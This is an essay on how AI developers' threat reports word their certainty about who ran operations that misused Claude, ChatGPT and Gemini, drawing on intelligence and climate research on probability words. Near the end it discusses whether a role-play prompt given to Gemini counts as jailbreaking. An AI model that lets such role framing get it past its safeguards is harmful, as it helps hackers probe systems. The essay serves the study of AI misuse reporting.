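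The evidence that a state client ordered the work in Syria is more ambiguous. The actor looked for targets who had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Anthropic points out that nobody could use those relatives as leverage without help from China's domestic security services. But a firm could collect the information on its own initiative and hope to sell it. It is also unclear whether the "low confidence" covers only the choice between a contractor and a state body (state-ordered or state-executed on Healey's scale), or also the possibility that nobody in the government ordered the operation.

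Anthropic had medium confidence in a similar judgment about GTG-14022, an actor who produced daily briefings on dissidents. Some briefings recommended enforcement action that only a state could take, which suggests that the actor was writing for officials. Anthropic also took the volume, 15 to 30 or more articles a day, as a sign of bureaucratic work. High volume is weaker evidence of this than it used to be. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), which draws on an interview with Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, reports that AI increasingly lets individual government employees or contractors automate work that once took a team. A firm preparing a demonstration for a possible client could also automate this work.

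Healey's categories also apply to non-state organisations. In GTG-84006, Anthropic linked an influence operation aimed at Iranians to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and to its political front. At least four of those involved worked for the front's official media outlets. They sent drafts to a committee for approval, used the phrase "per our contract" and often mentioned the group's leaders. Anthropic thought tasks were likely assigned centrally but could not verify the degree of central control.

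This distinction is sensible because an organisation can ask for a campaign without choosing its methods. The operators used an AI agent to impersonate a real activist and hold live political conversations with his contacts. The approval committee is decent evidence that someone senior reviewed some of the content, but much weaker evidence that the leadership ordered the impersonation, which an ambitious employee could have thought of. Writing that "the MEK directed the operation" would attribute every part of it to the leadership.

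The main uncertainty in GTG-27005 is who paid for the work. Anthropic investigated people in Russia who were developing software for a swarm of attack drones, and assessed that they were a small freelance team, not a state entity. It connected nine accounts to the group, eight of which did only ordinary freelance work. This is strong evidence that the group was not a military unit, but almost no evidence that it didn't have a military client.

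The team claimed funding from three sources, including Russia's Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this. A small team has a reason to exaggerate its official backing, but the claim might be true. If it is, "freelance" remains accurate but leaves out the most important fact about the team. A general research grant would make the work state-shaped, while a contract for this swarm would make it state-ordered. A bank record of a payment from the ministry would therefore not establish which it was unless it also showed what the payment was for.

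Developers sometimes find good evidence that someone directed an actor. In GTG-34007, which involved two Iranian surveillance units, Anthropic found evidence that the operators had responded to taskings from senior government officials. A tasking that comes before the work and matches it is strong evidence that someone ordered the work.

The published evidence is less direct for GTG-84002, a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood that Anthropic calls "UAE-directed" in its heading. In the text, Anthropic links the operation with high confidence to government officials in the United Arab Emirates. It also says the operator's master file named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work, but a consultant hoping for a contract might address reports to them too. Anthropic may well have stronger evidence that it didn't publish, but its stated high confidence applies to the link with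 officials, not to the claim that they directed the campaign.

### "We found no evidence of direction"

This phrase, or a similar one, appears in several of Anthropic's cases. Readers can easily take it to mean that nobody directed the operation. How much it supports that conclusion depends on how likely the investigators were to find evidence of direction if there was any.

Suppose investigators think there is a 30% chance that a political party directed a campaign. They search and find nothing. If the party did direct the campaign, their search had some probability *d* of finding out. The chance that the party directed it is now

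0.3(1 − *d*) / [0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.7]

If investigators only look quickly through the chat logs, *d*, the chance that they would find evidence of direction if the operator was directed, might be 10%. If they find none, the probability that someone directed the operator is about 28%, and they have learned almost nothing. If they also had the operator's bank records and messages with clients, *d* might be 90%, and that probability would be about 4%. They could truthfully write "we found no evidence of direction" in both cases.

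The value of *d* is probably low for many state operations. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, a paper about states that delegate cyberattacks, points out that a government can hide its role by giving the operational work to non-state agents. A government that hires a contractor for this reason will presumably try to keep its name out of the contractor's prompts.

In GTG-54002, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It saw signs that the work might serve one or more customers with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. It could not confirm who the customers were and found no evidence that any government directed the work. But investigators who can't identify the customers can't rule out that one is a government. The signs were also modest. Of at least 8,913 articles, 318 (under 4%) were about the Congo, although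 accounts tied to the country dominated the network's early following.

The Kenyan case has a similar problem. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and thought the operation was probably entirely domestic. It also said it didn't know who the operator was, and that the posts were plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition. The Kenyan government could be the client of a domestic operation, so evidence that no foreigners took part would not help rule it out.

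Different wordings imply different searches:

| Wording | What the investigators should have done |
|---|---|
| "We do not know whether the party directed it" | Nothing in particular |
| "We found no evidence that the party directed it" | Looked in places where such evidence could have been, and said which |
| "The party probably did not direct it" | Made a search that would probably have found direction, or found good evidence for another explanation |
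| "We have evidence that the party did not direct it" | Found something that would be surprising if the party had directed it |

An email in which the party turns the operator down would justify the last wording. Anthropic found somewhat similar evidence in GTG-84005, an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. It linked the platform to a technology company in Istanbul and found that the actor had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator. People don't usually pitch for work they already have, so the pitch is some evidence that the regulator wasn't yet a client. The pitch doesn't show whether the actor had other clients or whether the regulator later became one, though Anthropic found no evidence that it succeeded.

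"No proof" means something different, because investigators can have plenty of evidence and still lack proof. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic wrote that it had "no proof" that the party was involved and "no evidence" that any state was. It may have meant the same thing both times, but a careful reader could conclude that it had some evidence against the party.

### What the biology cases show about intent

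Users sometimes write down what they intend. The Bangladeshi operator noted that "no one knows the news is fake", which leaves little doubt that the operator meant to deceive people, though the motive could still be political or financial. In GTG-27006, a procurement manager in Moscow wrote briefings to a director describing a purchasing scheme as a way around European trade controls. In emails to suppliers, the manager obscured who the buyers were. Anthropic had good reason to trust the briefings more, because the manager had an obvious motive to mislead suppliers and much less reason to invent a sanctions problem for the director.

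Anthropic had no such statements in the same report's five biology cases. The users were working scientists whose dual-use research could help people develop medicines or weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and wrote that it does "not assert that they intended harm".

In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story, Klein told Volz that nobody announces "in a comic book kind of way" that they want to build a weapon. One of the five cases involved a grant application for virus research at a military institute. Klein said Anthropic didn't know whether anyone planned to turn the results into a weapon, but he found it concerning that a military institution was doing that kind of work.

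The military connection is evidence of a weapons programme, because such a programme is more likely than a typical university to work through a military institute. But armies also pay for research on vaccines and treatments, since soldiers catch diseases. The starting odds also matter. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

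The scientists also concealed their locations, and one told Claude to keep parts of some progress reports vague. Concealing a location is weak evidence of bad intent, since users in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve routinely do it. The vagueness is more suspicious, although secrecy rules or fear of competitors could explain it. Another researcher cited articles about the dual-use nature of such work. This shows awareness of the risk, but many responsible scientists in the field would also be aware of it.

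Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors hide their intentions behind plausible research, so an openly malicious request is often a sign of an amateur. This is probably true, but an investigator could easily misuse it by treating an innocent appearance as a sign of cunning, which would make it impossible for anyone to look innocent. If a skilled weapons developer and an honest scientist would both send innocent-looking requests, those requests have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and can't help to tell the two apart.

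Even a scientist's sincere account of their work might not establish its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An investigator who knew exactly what such a researcher intended would have learned nothing about what the programme's directors intended.

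Anthropic could ban the accounts without resolving any of this. It prohibits access from the regions concerned, and it told Volz that it had erred on the side of caution because missing a real threat could have severe consequences. Publishing was harder because a report about misuse suggests bad intent before the reader reaches any particular case. Anthropic included a sentence declining to assert harmful intent, but it also introduced the whole report as a disclosure of "malicious misuse" and put the five cases under the heading of biological misuse, both of which suggest such intent.

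News reports differed in how much of Anthropic's uncertainty about the researchers' intent they kept. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) kept the word "possible" in its full headline, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that Anthropic didn't know what the researchers were trying to do. The headline of *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) treats the purpose of the research as established. The headline of *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) goes further and describes attempts to build the weapons. An Associated Press story, WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), begins by attributing the research to "bad actors".

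Common Dreams, a progressive news site, made the opposite mistake. It wrote that Anthropic had clarified that it had found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to use its technology for nefarious purposes. Anthropic had only declined to assert harmful intent, which it could have done even with strong suspicions.

Experts can also make a report's findings sound more certain. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, told Volz that it contained examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". He also said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. If he is right about those programmes, they are a good reason to start with a higher probability of harmful intent. But this was Weber's background knowledge, not something Anthropic had learned from the accounts, and a reader could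 easily mistake his description for the report's finding. Anthropic hadn't named the scientists, which at least partly protected them.

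## How do developers' threat reports express certainty now?

AI developers usually acknowledge some uncertainty in their threat reports. But they use different vocabularies, and they often don't say how sure they are of the claims that could do the most damage. OpenAI mostly says how likely it is that accounts came from a particular country. Anthropic sometimes gives a confidence level. Google Threat Intelligence Group prefers adjectives such as "suspected" and "PRC-nexus" (having some connection to the People's Republic of China).

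The table below compares Anthropic's report of September 2026, OpenAI's of February 2026 and Google's of May 2026. Google has published two more reports, in September and November, so its practice may have changed.

For Anthropic, each GTG number counts as one case, even if it covers several operations (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's internal name for an actor). There are 44 cases, including five biology cases without a number and excluding one number that refers back to an earlier report. The table leaves out the seven cases about distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, and counts the other 37. OpenAI's report has seven cases. Google doesn't divide its report into cases, so it has no total.

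| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability words | "Likely", "suspected", "plausibly" | "Likely" or "very likely" in 6 of 7 cases | "Likely", "suspected" |
| Confidence levels | In 5 of 37 cases | None | "High confidence", once |
| Definitions in the text | None | None | None |
| What the terms mostly apply to | Employers, clients, links to a state | Country of origin | How software was made and what it is for |
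| Evidence about the actor | Often, but not always when it names a company | Usually some | Little |
| Rival explanations | In a few cases, usually a contractor or a state body | Seldom | For some technical claims |
| Stated gaps | Often, including about identity | In most cases, mainly about effects outside ChatGPT | Few |

The companies may well define these terms internally, but a reader can't tell from these texts whether "very likely" means 80% or 95%, or what would raise medium confidence to high.

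OpenAI makes its attributions easy to find, because every case has a section headed "Actor". *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, keeps this layout. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published a week earlier, has a separate section for the company's assessment of attribution. In Anthropic's report, a reader may have to compare a heading, a summary, a list of findings and a note about the bans to work out the attribution.

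### Which claims the words apply to

OpenAI's probability words nearly always concern location. In one case, accounts in several countries generated comments about an alleged Russian cult leader's arrest in Argentina. OpenAI judged that parts of the activity "very likely" originated in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and that further activity "likely" originated in Argentina and Kazakhstan. The different wording presumably reflects a difference in confidence. The operation's Facebook pages publicly listed managers in the three "very likely" countries, but OpenAI mentions no such listing for the other two.

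But OpenAI doesn't say that this was the reason. In the operation aimed at African audiences, OpenAI wrote only "likely" even though the page settings listed Russia. The settings also listed Ukraine, which might explain the weaker word. Readers have to infer OpenAI's scale of certainty from examples like these.

OpenAI wrote that two of the cases "very likely originated in Cambodia". One is the romance scam whose workers gave their occupation as "scammer", and a few of those users said they were in Cambodia. The other is a network that posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to earlier scams. OpenAI published no evidence for the second network's location, though it may have had plenty, such as login records it didn't want to reveal.

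In both cases OpenAI adds that the activity "aligns with" public reporting on Chinese-led scam operations in Cambodia. A reader could easily conclude that Chinese gangs ran both networks. The romance scam offers some support for this, because workers had ChatGPT translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. OpenAI reports nothing similar about the fake lawyers. It applies "very likely" only to the country, so both attributions leave open who owned the business and whether the workers were there willingly, which can't be assumed in a Cambodian scam compound.

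Anthropic's confidence levels apply to a wider range of claims. The best example is GTG-14022, the actor who produced daily briefings on dissidents. Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters belonged to the same actor, and medium confidence that the actor was a contractor rather than a state body. It thought the contractor's clients were "likely" connected to China's state security or propaganda apparatus. Readers can therefore doubt that the actor was a contractor while accepting that both clusters belonged to it, and they know Anthropic considered that it might be a state body.

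The published evidence fits these levels less well. Anthropic says shared infrastructure connects the two clusters, which is decent support. But hardly anything in its account favours a contractor over a government office. The actor kept an operating manual, followed official rules on terminology and produced briefings at a steady pace, all of which a government office would do too. Anthropic may have seen a contract or an invoice that it didn't publish, but a reader with only the report might reasonably lean towards the government office.

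A developer can also have high confidence in a vague claim. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the two Iranian surveillance units in GTG-34007 were "associated with" paramilitary domestic security entities. That phrase could describe an agency's own staff, a contractor or a group of volunteers. Every unit that belongs to an agency is also associated with it, so association is always at least as probable as membership. Suppose investigators think there is a 95% chance that a unit is associated with some security agency, a 75% chance that it belongs to one, and a 50% chance that it belongs to a particular one. They can honestly report high confidence if they claim only association, but many readers will remember that Iran's security services did it.

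Anthropic's evidence in this case would support a more specific claim than association, so the vague verb may understate what the investigators knew. The units responded to tasks assigned by senior officials, vetted candidates for official positions and fed information into a shared case-management system.

In GTG-24015, four people used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media, and Anthropic was highly confident that state-owned and state-funded outlets received and published it. Outsiders can partly check this claim. For example, Anthropic found a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that exactly matched text from Claude.

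The high confidence doesn't cover who the four people were. Anthropic describes one as a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, without giving a confidence level or explaining how it identified this person. Very few people can have held that job, so the description nearly names someone. The confidence level would have been more useful on this identification, because a mistake here would harm an individual, while a mistake about whether Sputnik published a text would harm almost nobody.

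The same mismatch appears in GTG-84002, the "UAE-directed" campaign in which Anthropic has high confidence only in the link to officials. Anthropic also quotes the operator's internal reports, which called the "independence" of a network of fake accounts its "greatest strategic asset". Anthropic treats this as an admission that the operator was hiding the network's "state-directed nature". The remark suggests the independence was a pretence, but an operator working for a private patron could have written the same thing.

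Google Threat Intelligence Group explains its reasoning best when it writes about software. It found that APT27, a hacking group it connects to China, had used Gemini to help build a tool for managing a fleet of devices. Google thought the tool was probably for an anonymity network and not an ordinary VPN, because its settings sent traffic through three relays and a VPN typically uses one. Here Google states the alternative explanation and gives evidence that distinguishes the two. The report gives no comparable reasoning for its claims about who the actors are.

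### Names without a confidence level

At least eight of Anthropic's 37 cases name a company, a government body or a political organisation without giving a confidence level. In GTG-54002, Anthropic traced a network of fake news sites to LKM Company, a French agency. It explains how it connected the sites to a single account, but not how it connected that account to the agency. In GTG-84005, it reports "clear links" between an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia and the Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, but doesn't say what those links were.

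An attribution can lack a confidence level even when the evidence for it is strong. In GTG-34001, Anthropic connected three influence operations to three named Iranian propaganda institutions without giving a confidence level, although the evidence is some of the best in the report. The users repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were, their documents had the institutions' branding in the footers, and public sources confirmed some of their roles.

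This makes it hard for readers, including the companies Anthropic names, to know how a plain statement compares with "high confidence". Anthropic may leave out a confidence level when it is practically certain, which would mean it is more sure about LKM than about the Emirati officials. Or the investigators who wrote up some cases may not have added one.

Leaving out the confidence level is a bigger problem when a conclusion depends on several steps. In GTG-04001, Anthropic linked the propagandist in the Central African Republic to Politology, an influence branch of the Wagner group. It says Politology is "assessed to have come under the control of" Russia's foreign intelligence service in late 2023, and concludes that this was a "Russian state-directed covert operation". That is true only if the propagandist worked for Politology, the intelligence service controlled Politology, and that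 control extended to this operation. If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 73% chance. Anthropic gives no confidence level for any step, and it opens the case by calling the operation "state-aligned", a much weaker claim.

Anthropic was more explicit about the limits of its attribution in GTG-17001. An actor in China used Claude to draft documents for an anti-torpedo system while posing as a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Anthropic assessed that the actor was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, but said it "cannot attribute the activity to a specific entity or actor". These statements are compatible because the first describes only the kind of organisation, and the second tells readers not to guess which one it was. "Associated" is still vague, though. The actor was trying to get a Chinese manufacturer to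 approve the specification, and either an employee or an outside supplier might want that.

The most important attribution in OpenAI's February report has no probability word. OpenAI banned an account "linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement", which makes claims about whose account it was and about that person's affiliation. An "individual associated with" the police could be an officer, a civilian analyst or a contractor. OpenAI doesn't name an agency or a city, or say whether the person's superiors knew that the person was using ChatGPT to edit status reports.

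OpenAI published good evidence that the user knew about real operations. One status report mentioned an unusual hashtag that called Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, a right-wing "symbiont". OpenAI found small numbers of posts with that hashtag on several platforms from late October 2025. The user also described a website as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", the exact wording of the logo on a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation in 2024. An outsider who was making things up would probably not have got these details right. But a contractor who wrote reports for the police would know them as well as an officer would, so the matches don't prove where the user worked.

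OpenAI then makes a much larger claim when it writes that "the available evidence suggests" Chinese law enforcement is carrying out a strategy to silence critics at home and abroad. It used the same phrase in October, in a passage that Antoniuk quotes, when it judged that the researchers in Latin America didn't know they were working for Russians. Readers can tell from the phrase that OpenAI has some evidence, but not how strong it is.

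OpenAI was more careful with the user's individual claims. One prompt described a campaign to spread false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. OpenAI found an X account that posted an obituary for him in August 2023, and Voice of America's Chinese service reported in October that such claims had spread in August. But OpenAI said this wasn't enough to tie the account to a specific operation. Most of the gaps OpenAI admits in the February report are of this kind. For example, it couldn't confirm how planted articles got into regional news outlets in Argentina. It says much less about the gaps in its knowledge of the users themselves.

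### Qualifiers that disappear

Developers sometimes state a doubt in one place and drop it in another. In OpenAI's executive summary, the scam that "very likely originated in Cambodia" appears under the words "Semi-automated romance from Cambodia". At the start of its August report on the Burke Institute, OpenAI refers to accounts "originating in Russia", although it judged that they very likely originated there. Even a heading has room for such a qualifier. One in the February report begins "Likely China-origin activity", and OpenAI also kept the word "likely" in the opening of its June report.

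Google Threat Intelligence Group did the same in May. Its executive summary links some malware to "suspected Russia-nexus threat actors", but the body of the report calls the activity that delivered the malware "Russia-nexus", without "suspected".

Anthropic wrote that some criminals were "suspected to be affiliates" of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, but called them "ShinyHunters smash-and-grab opportunists" in its heading for the case. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also left out "suspected" and called them "affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime collective".

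CyberScoop also reported that two Chinese undergraduates ran the hacking operation in Changsha, whereas Anthropic had said only that two of the operators were undergraduates. The journalist made that mistake, but Anthropic is partly to blame for the missing "suspected", because a reporter who skims the headings would never see it. The same article did keep "likely" when it described a user whom Anthropic had called likely affiliated with China's army.

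Even Anthropic's case numbers may convey an attribution. In its September report, 25 of them begin with 1, 2 or 3. Those that begin with 1 all belong to actors that Anthropic connects to China, those with 2 to Russia and those with 3 to Iran. Anthropic describes the numbers only as internal designators, and there is an exception to the pattern, since the number for the Russian operation in the Central African Republic begins with 0. But if the first digit stands for a country, it can't be used to show how confident Anthropic is about that country, and other researchers who adopt the number will repeat the attribution.

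### Did Google use an attribution as evidence?

flyingpenguin's *Mark of the Prompt*, a post on a security blog, makes a more serious complaint about Google's May report. Google had described how UNC2814, a hacking cluster that it tracks, asked Gemini to act as a security expert and help look for flaws in routers and file-transfer software. It presented this as jailbreaking, which means getting around a model's safeguards. The blogger objected that honest security researchers make such requests all the time. If an analyst at Google's own security firm, Mandiant, had typed the prompt, nobody would have flagged it. Google was therefore treating the attribution itself as the evidence of wrongdoing.

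Google Threat Intelligence Group presents UNC2814 as a cluster it already knew and reports what the cluster asked Gemini for. Nothing in its text suggests that Google identified UNC2814 from the prompt and then judged the prompt malicious because it came from UNC2814, which would be circular. Google can also recognise a hacking group without relying on Gemini. The May report draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and Google's own research, and CyberInsider describes a similar mix of sources for the September report.

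Developers can also reasonably use identity as evidence of purpose. Someone who has broken into networks before is more likely to misuse a flaw in a router than an engineer at the router's manufacturer is. But if the prompt would look the same from either, the claim of misuse can only be about as certain as the attribution.

Suppose a user from the hacking cluster would have a harmful purpose 95% of the time, and anyone else who sent this prompt would have one 5% of the time. If Google is 90% sure that the user belongs to the cluster, the chance of a harmful purpose is

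0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

If it is only 60% sure, the chance falls to 59%.

Readers can't make even a rough estimate of this kind, because Google doesn't say in the report how it identified UNC2814 or how sure it was. It introduces the cluster as an example of activity associated with China and North Korea, without saying which of the two it means. flyingpenguin is right to complain about this, but goes too far in comparing Google's approach to McCarthyism and asking whether the users looked "too Chinese", because Google may have had evidence it didn't publish.

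The objection to the word "jailbreaking" is stronger. Google calls the scenarios in the prompts "fabricated" but doesn't say which part was untrue. flyingpenguin slightly misreads Google's printed example, in which the user gives the role of expert to the model rather than claiming it. The user does claim to be checking a device for flaws, and that may well have been true. Google also doesn't report whether Gemini would have refused the same request without the role, and if it would have answered anyway, there was no safeguard to get around.

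flyingpenguin also challenges the report's only statement of high confidence. Google was highly confident that criminals had used an AI model to help discover a previously unknown software flaw and turn it into a working attack. The attack script had long explanatory comments, a textbook style and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script. It is much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google adds that models are good at spotting this kind of logical mistake and that standard scanning tools are not. That counts against a scanner having found it, but not against a human.

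Google gave one confidence level to two claims that deserved different ones. A comment under the post complains that a New York Times headline left out Google's "we believe". The headline, "Google Says Criminal Hackers Used A.I. to Find a Major Software Flaw", did attribute the claim to Google, but it reported that the hackers used AI to find the flaw, which is the claim with the weaker evidence.

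### A defined scale for reach

Developers are more systematic in reporting how far an influence operation spread than in reporting how certain they are about who ran it. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Breakout Scale, a six-point scale from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Category 1 covers content that stays within one community on one platform, Category 3 covers content that has spread to multiple communities on multiple platforms, and Category 4 covers content that has reached mainstream media. Anthropic describes the scale in a separate section, and OpenAI links to the full definition.

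Anthropic gives a Breakout category for eight of its nine influence operations, but a confidence level for only two. OpenAI gives a category for three of its four. Both companies briefly explain why they chose each category. Anthropic put the Emirati case in Category 3 and said that a higher category would require evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy. It could have done the same for GTG-14022 by saying what evidence would raise its confidence that a contractor was involved from medium to high.

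An operation's reach is easier to judge than who was responsible for it, since posts and view counts are often public and contracts seldom are. Developers therefore have good reason to be less certain about who was responsible. But this difficulty hardly justifies leaving "likely" undefined, because a developer can say what range of probabilities the word covers however hard the case is.

The definitions also let readers dispute a rating. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category 3 because matching videos had appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. It put the French network in Category 2, despite its roughly 70 websites and hundreds of X accounts, because it saw no sign of a breakout beyond them. By the same reasoning, the Bangladeshi operation might belong in Category 2 too. Anthropic may have a good answer, perhaps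 that some of the channels belonged to other people. But a reader who thinks GTG-14022 deserved low confidence instead of medium can't make that kind of argument, because Anthropic hasn't said what either level requires.

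## How do readers understand words such as "likely" and "high confidence"?

When a developer writes "very likely" without defining it, readers have to decide for themselves what it means. Studies since the 1960s, mostly using sentences from intelligence and climate reports, have found that readers' interpretations vary widely. A separate table of definitions barely helps. Printing a number beside the word helps much more, although it helps little with terms such as "high confidence".

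### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies told their government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

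Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. They had worked on the sentence together without noticing that they disagreed about it. The same could easily happen at a developer, where an investigator, a lawyer and a press officer might all approve "likely linked to the ministry" with three different probabilities in mind.

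Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* used the episode to argue for a fixed vocabulary. One of his examples was an aerial photograph of an airfield. It held only military aircraft and resembled known bases, but nobody had proof that it was a military airfield. Kent thought the evidence made this about 90% likely, so an analyst should write "almost certainly". Attribution requires the same sort of judgment, because investigators usually have only indirect evidence of who ran the accounts.

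Kent proposed five grades:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

He had first tried 11 phrases, but decided that the evidence couldn't justify such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. He listed "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", which might surprise a developer that uses the phrase for claims it is nearly sure of. He wanted analysts to use "possible" only for things whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never to write "distinctly possible" or "a serious possibility".

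Kent never got the table officially adopted. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a "bogus precision". He conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the analyst chooses the word.

Even experienced readers can disagree about what expressions of probability mean. In one test, 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence publications saw sentences that differed only in the phrase expressing probability, and gave a percentage for each. They mostly agreed about "better than even", but their answers varied enormously for many other phrases. They knew Sherman Kent's scale, which assigns percentages to such phrases, but their answers didn't follow it. In another case, an analyst who had written that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week" said he meant a 30% chance, while a colleague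 who had helped prepare the statement thought it meant 80%.

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed the vocabulary of intelligence reports and found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest.

### The climate panel's words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, publishes a scale that defines words such as "likely" as ranges of probability. In its 2007 report, "likely" meant a probability above 66% and "very likely" one above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the scale. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences, most of them taken directly from the report. For each sentence, the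 volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the writers had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the wording.

Among volunteers who saw only the sentences, 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely within the IPCC's official range, which starts at 90%. Among those who also saw the IPCC's table and could reopen it at any time, only 6% did. This test is strict, since someone who answered "85% to 99%" would fail it. But about 32% of the first group and 27% of the second gave ranges entirely below 90%, which is a real misunderstanding. Both groups interpreted the words as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC meant.

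In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the Illinois work with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same pattern. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants took "very likely" in one sentence to mean around 70%. Adding numbers beside the words doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Translation may make the problem worse. *Lost in translation*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's meanings and varied more. This is a concern for a developer whose English report accuses a company abroad.

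### Words and numbers in intelligence reports

The IPCC's scale is unusually confusing, because a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". American intelligence agencies use a scale whose ranges don't overlap. "Likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this scale on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from American intelligence reports in one of four formats, then gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the writers meant.

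| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Definition appears when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

A glossary fails partly because people don't look at it. Only 47% of those who had a link to the glossary ever clicked it, and they typically used it for two of the eight statements. Even among those who clicked, the overlap rose only to 44%.

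The overlap scores understate how well readers understood the words. If the official range is 55–80% and a reader answers 60–75%, the ranges share 15 of 25 points, so the reader scores only 60% despite having understood the word. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the same data so that such a reader got 100%. The averages rose to 51% for words alone and 82% for brackets. Brackets still scored much higher, so the main finding holds under both scoring methods.

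A word such as "likely" may add nothing when readers already have a numerical range. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people in Canada and the United States a fictional intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast used a word, a numerical range or both, and most participants had first seen NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90%. About 40% of those who then read only the word gave a best estimate inside the correct range, compared with about 69% of those who read the range alone or with the word.

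Among people who saw only words, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same, both close to 50%. Most of these people probably knew the difference between the words, but between a quarter and two fifths of them, depending on how strictly one counts, answered 50%, perhaps to mean "I don't know". The wording may also have prompted this answer, since the sentence was about whether *half* of the civilians would survive and these readers had seen no other figure. When the researchers excluded the people who answered 50%, the gap between words and numbers shrank but did not disappear.

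The participants also made mistakes unrelated to vocabulary. About 19% gave a best estimate below their own lowest value or above their own highest, and this was no more common with words than with numbers. Some of the 31% who missed a range printed in the sentence were probably not paying attention. A developer that prints numbers should therefore expect readers to understand it much better, but far from perfectly.

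Mandel and Irwin also argue for numbers on the grounds that words can carry hidden advice. "There is some possibility that it will work" draws attention to success, whereas "it is quite uncertain that it will work" emphasizes failure. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described with the first kind of wording, although other people had given the two phrases the same probability. A threat report could have this effect by accident. "We cannot rule out that the ministry was involved" and "the ministry was probably not involved" might both describe a 20% chance, but only the first would encourage a journalist to write about the ministry.

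### What readers make of "high confidence"

A confidence level should change only the range around an estimate, not the estimate itself. If a claim is 70% likely, high confidence might mean a range of 65% to 75%, and low confidence a range of 45% to 90%. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) found that readers don't interpret confidence levels this way. In two experiments with 481 and 624 people, changing the confidence level moved readers' estimates more than it changed the width of their ranges. The 41 intelligence analysts who took part confused the two ideas as the other participants did.

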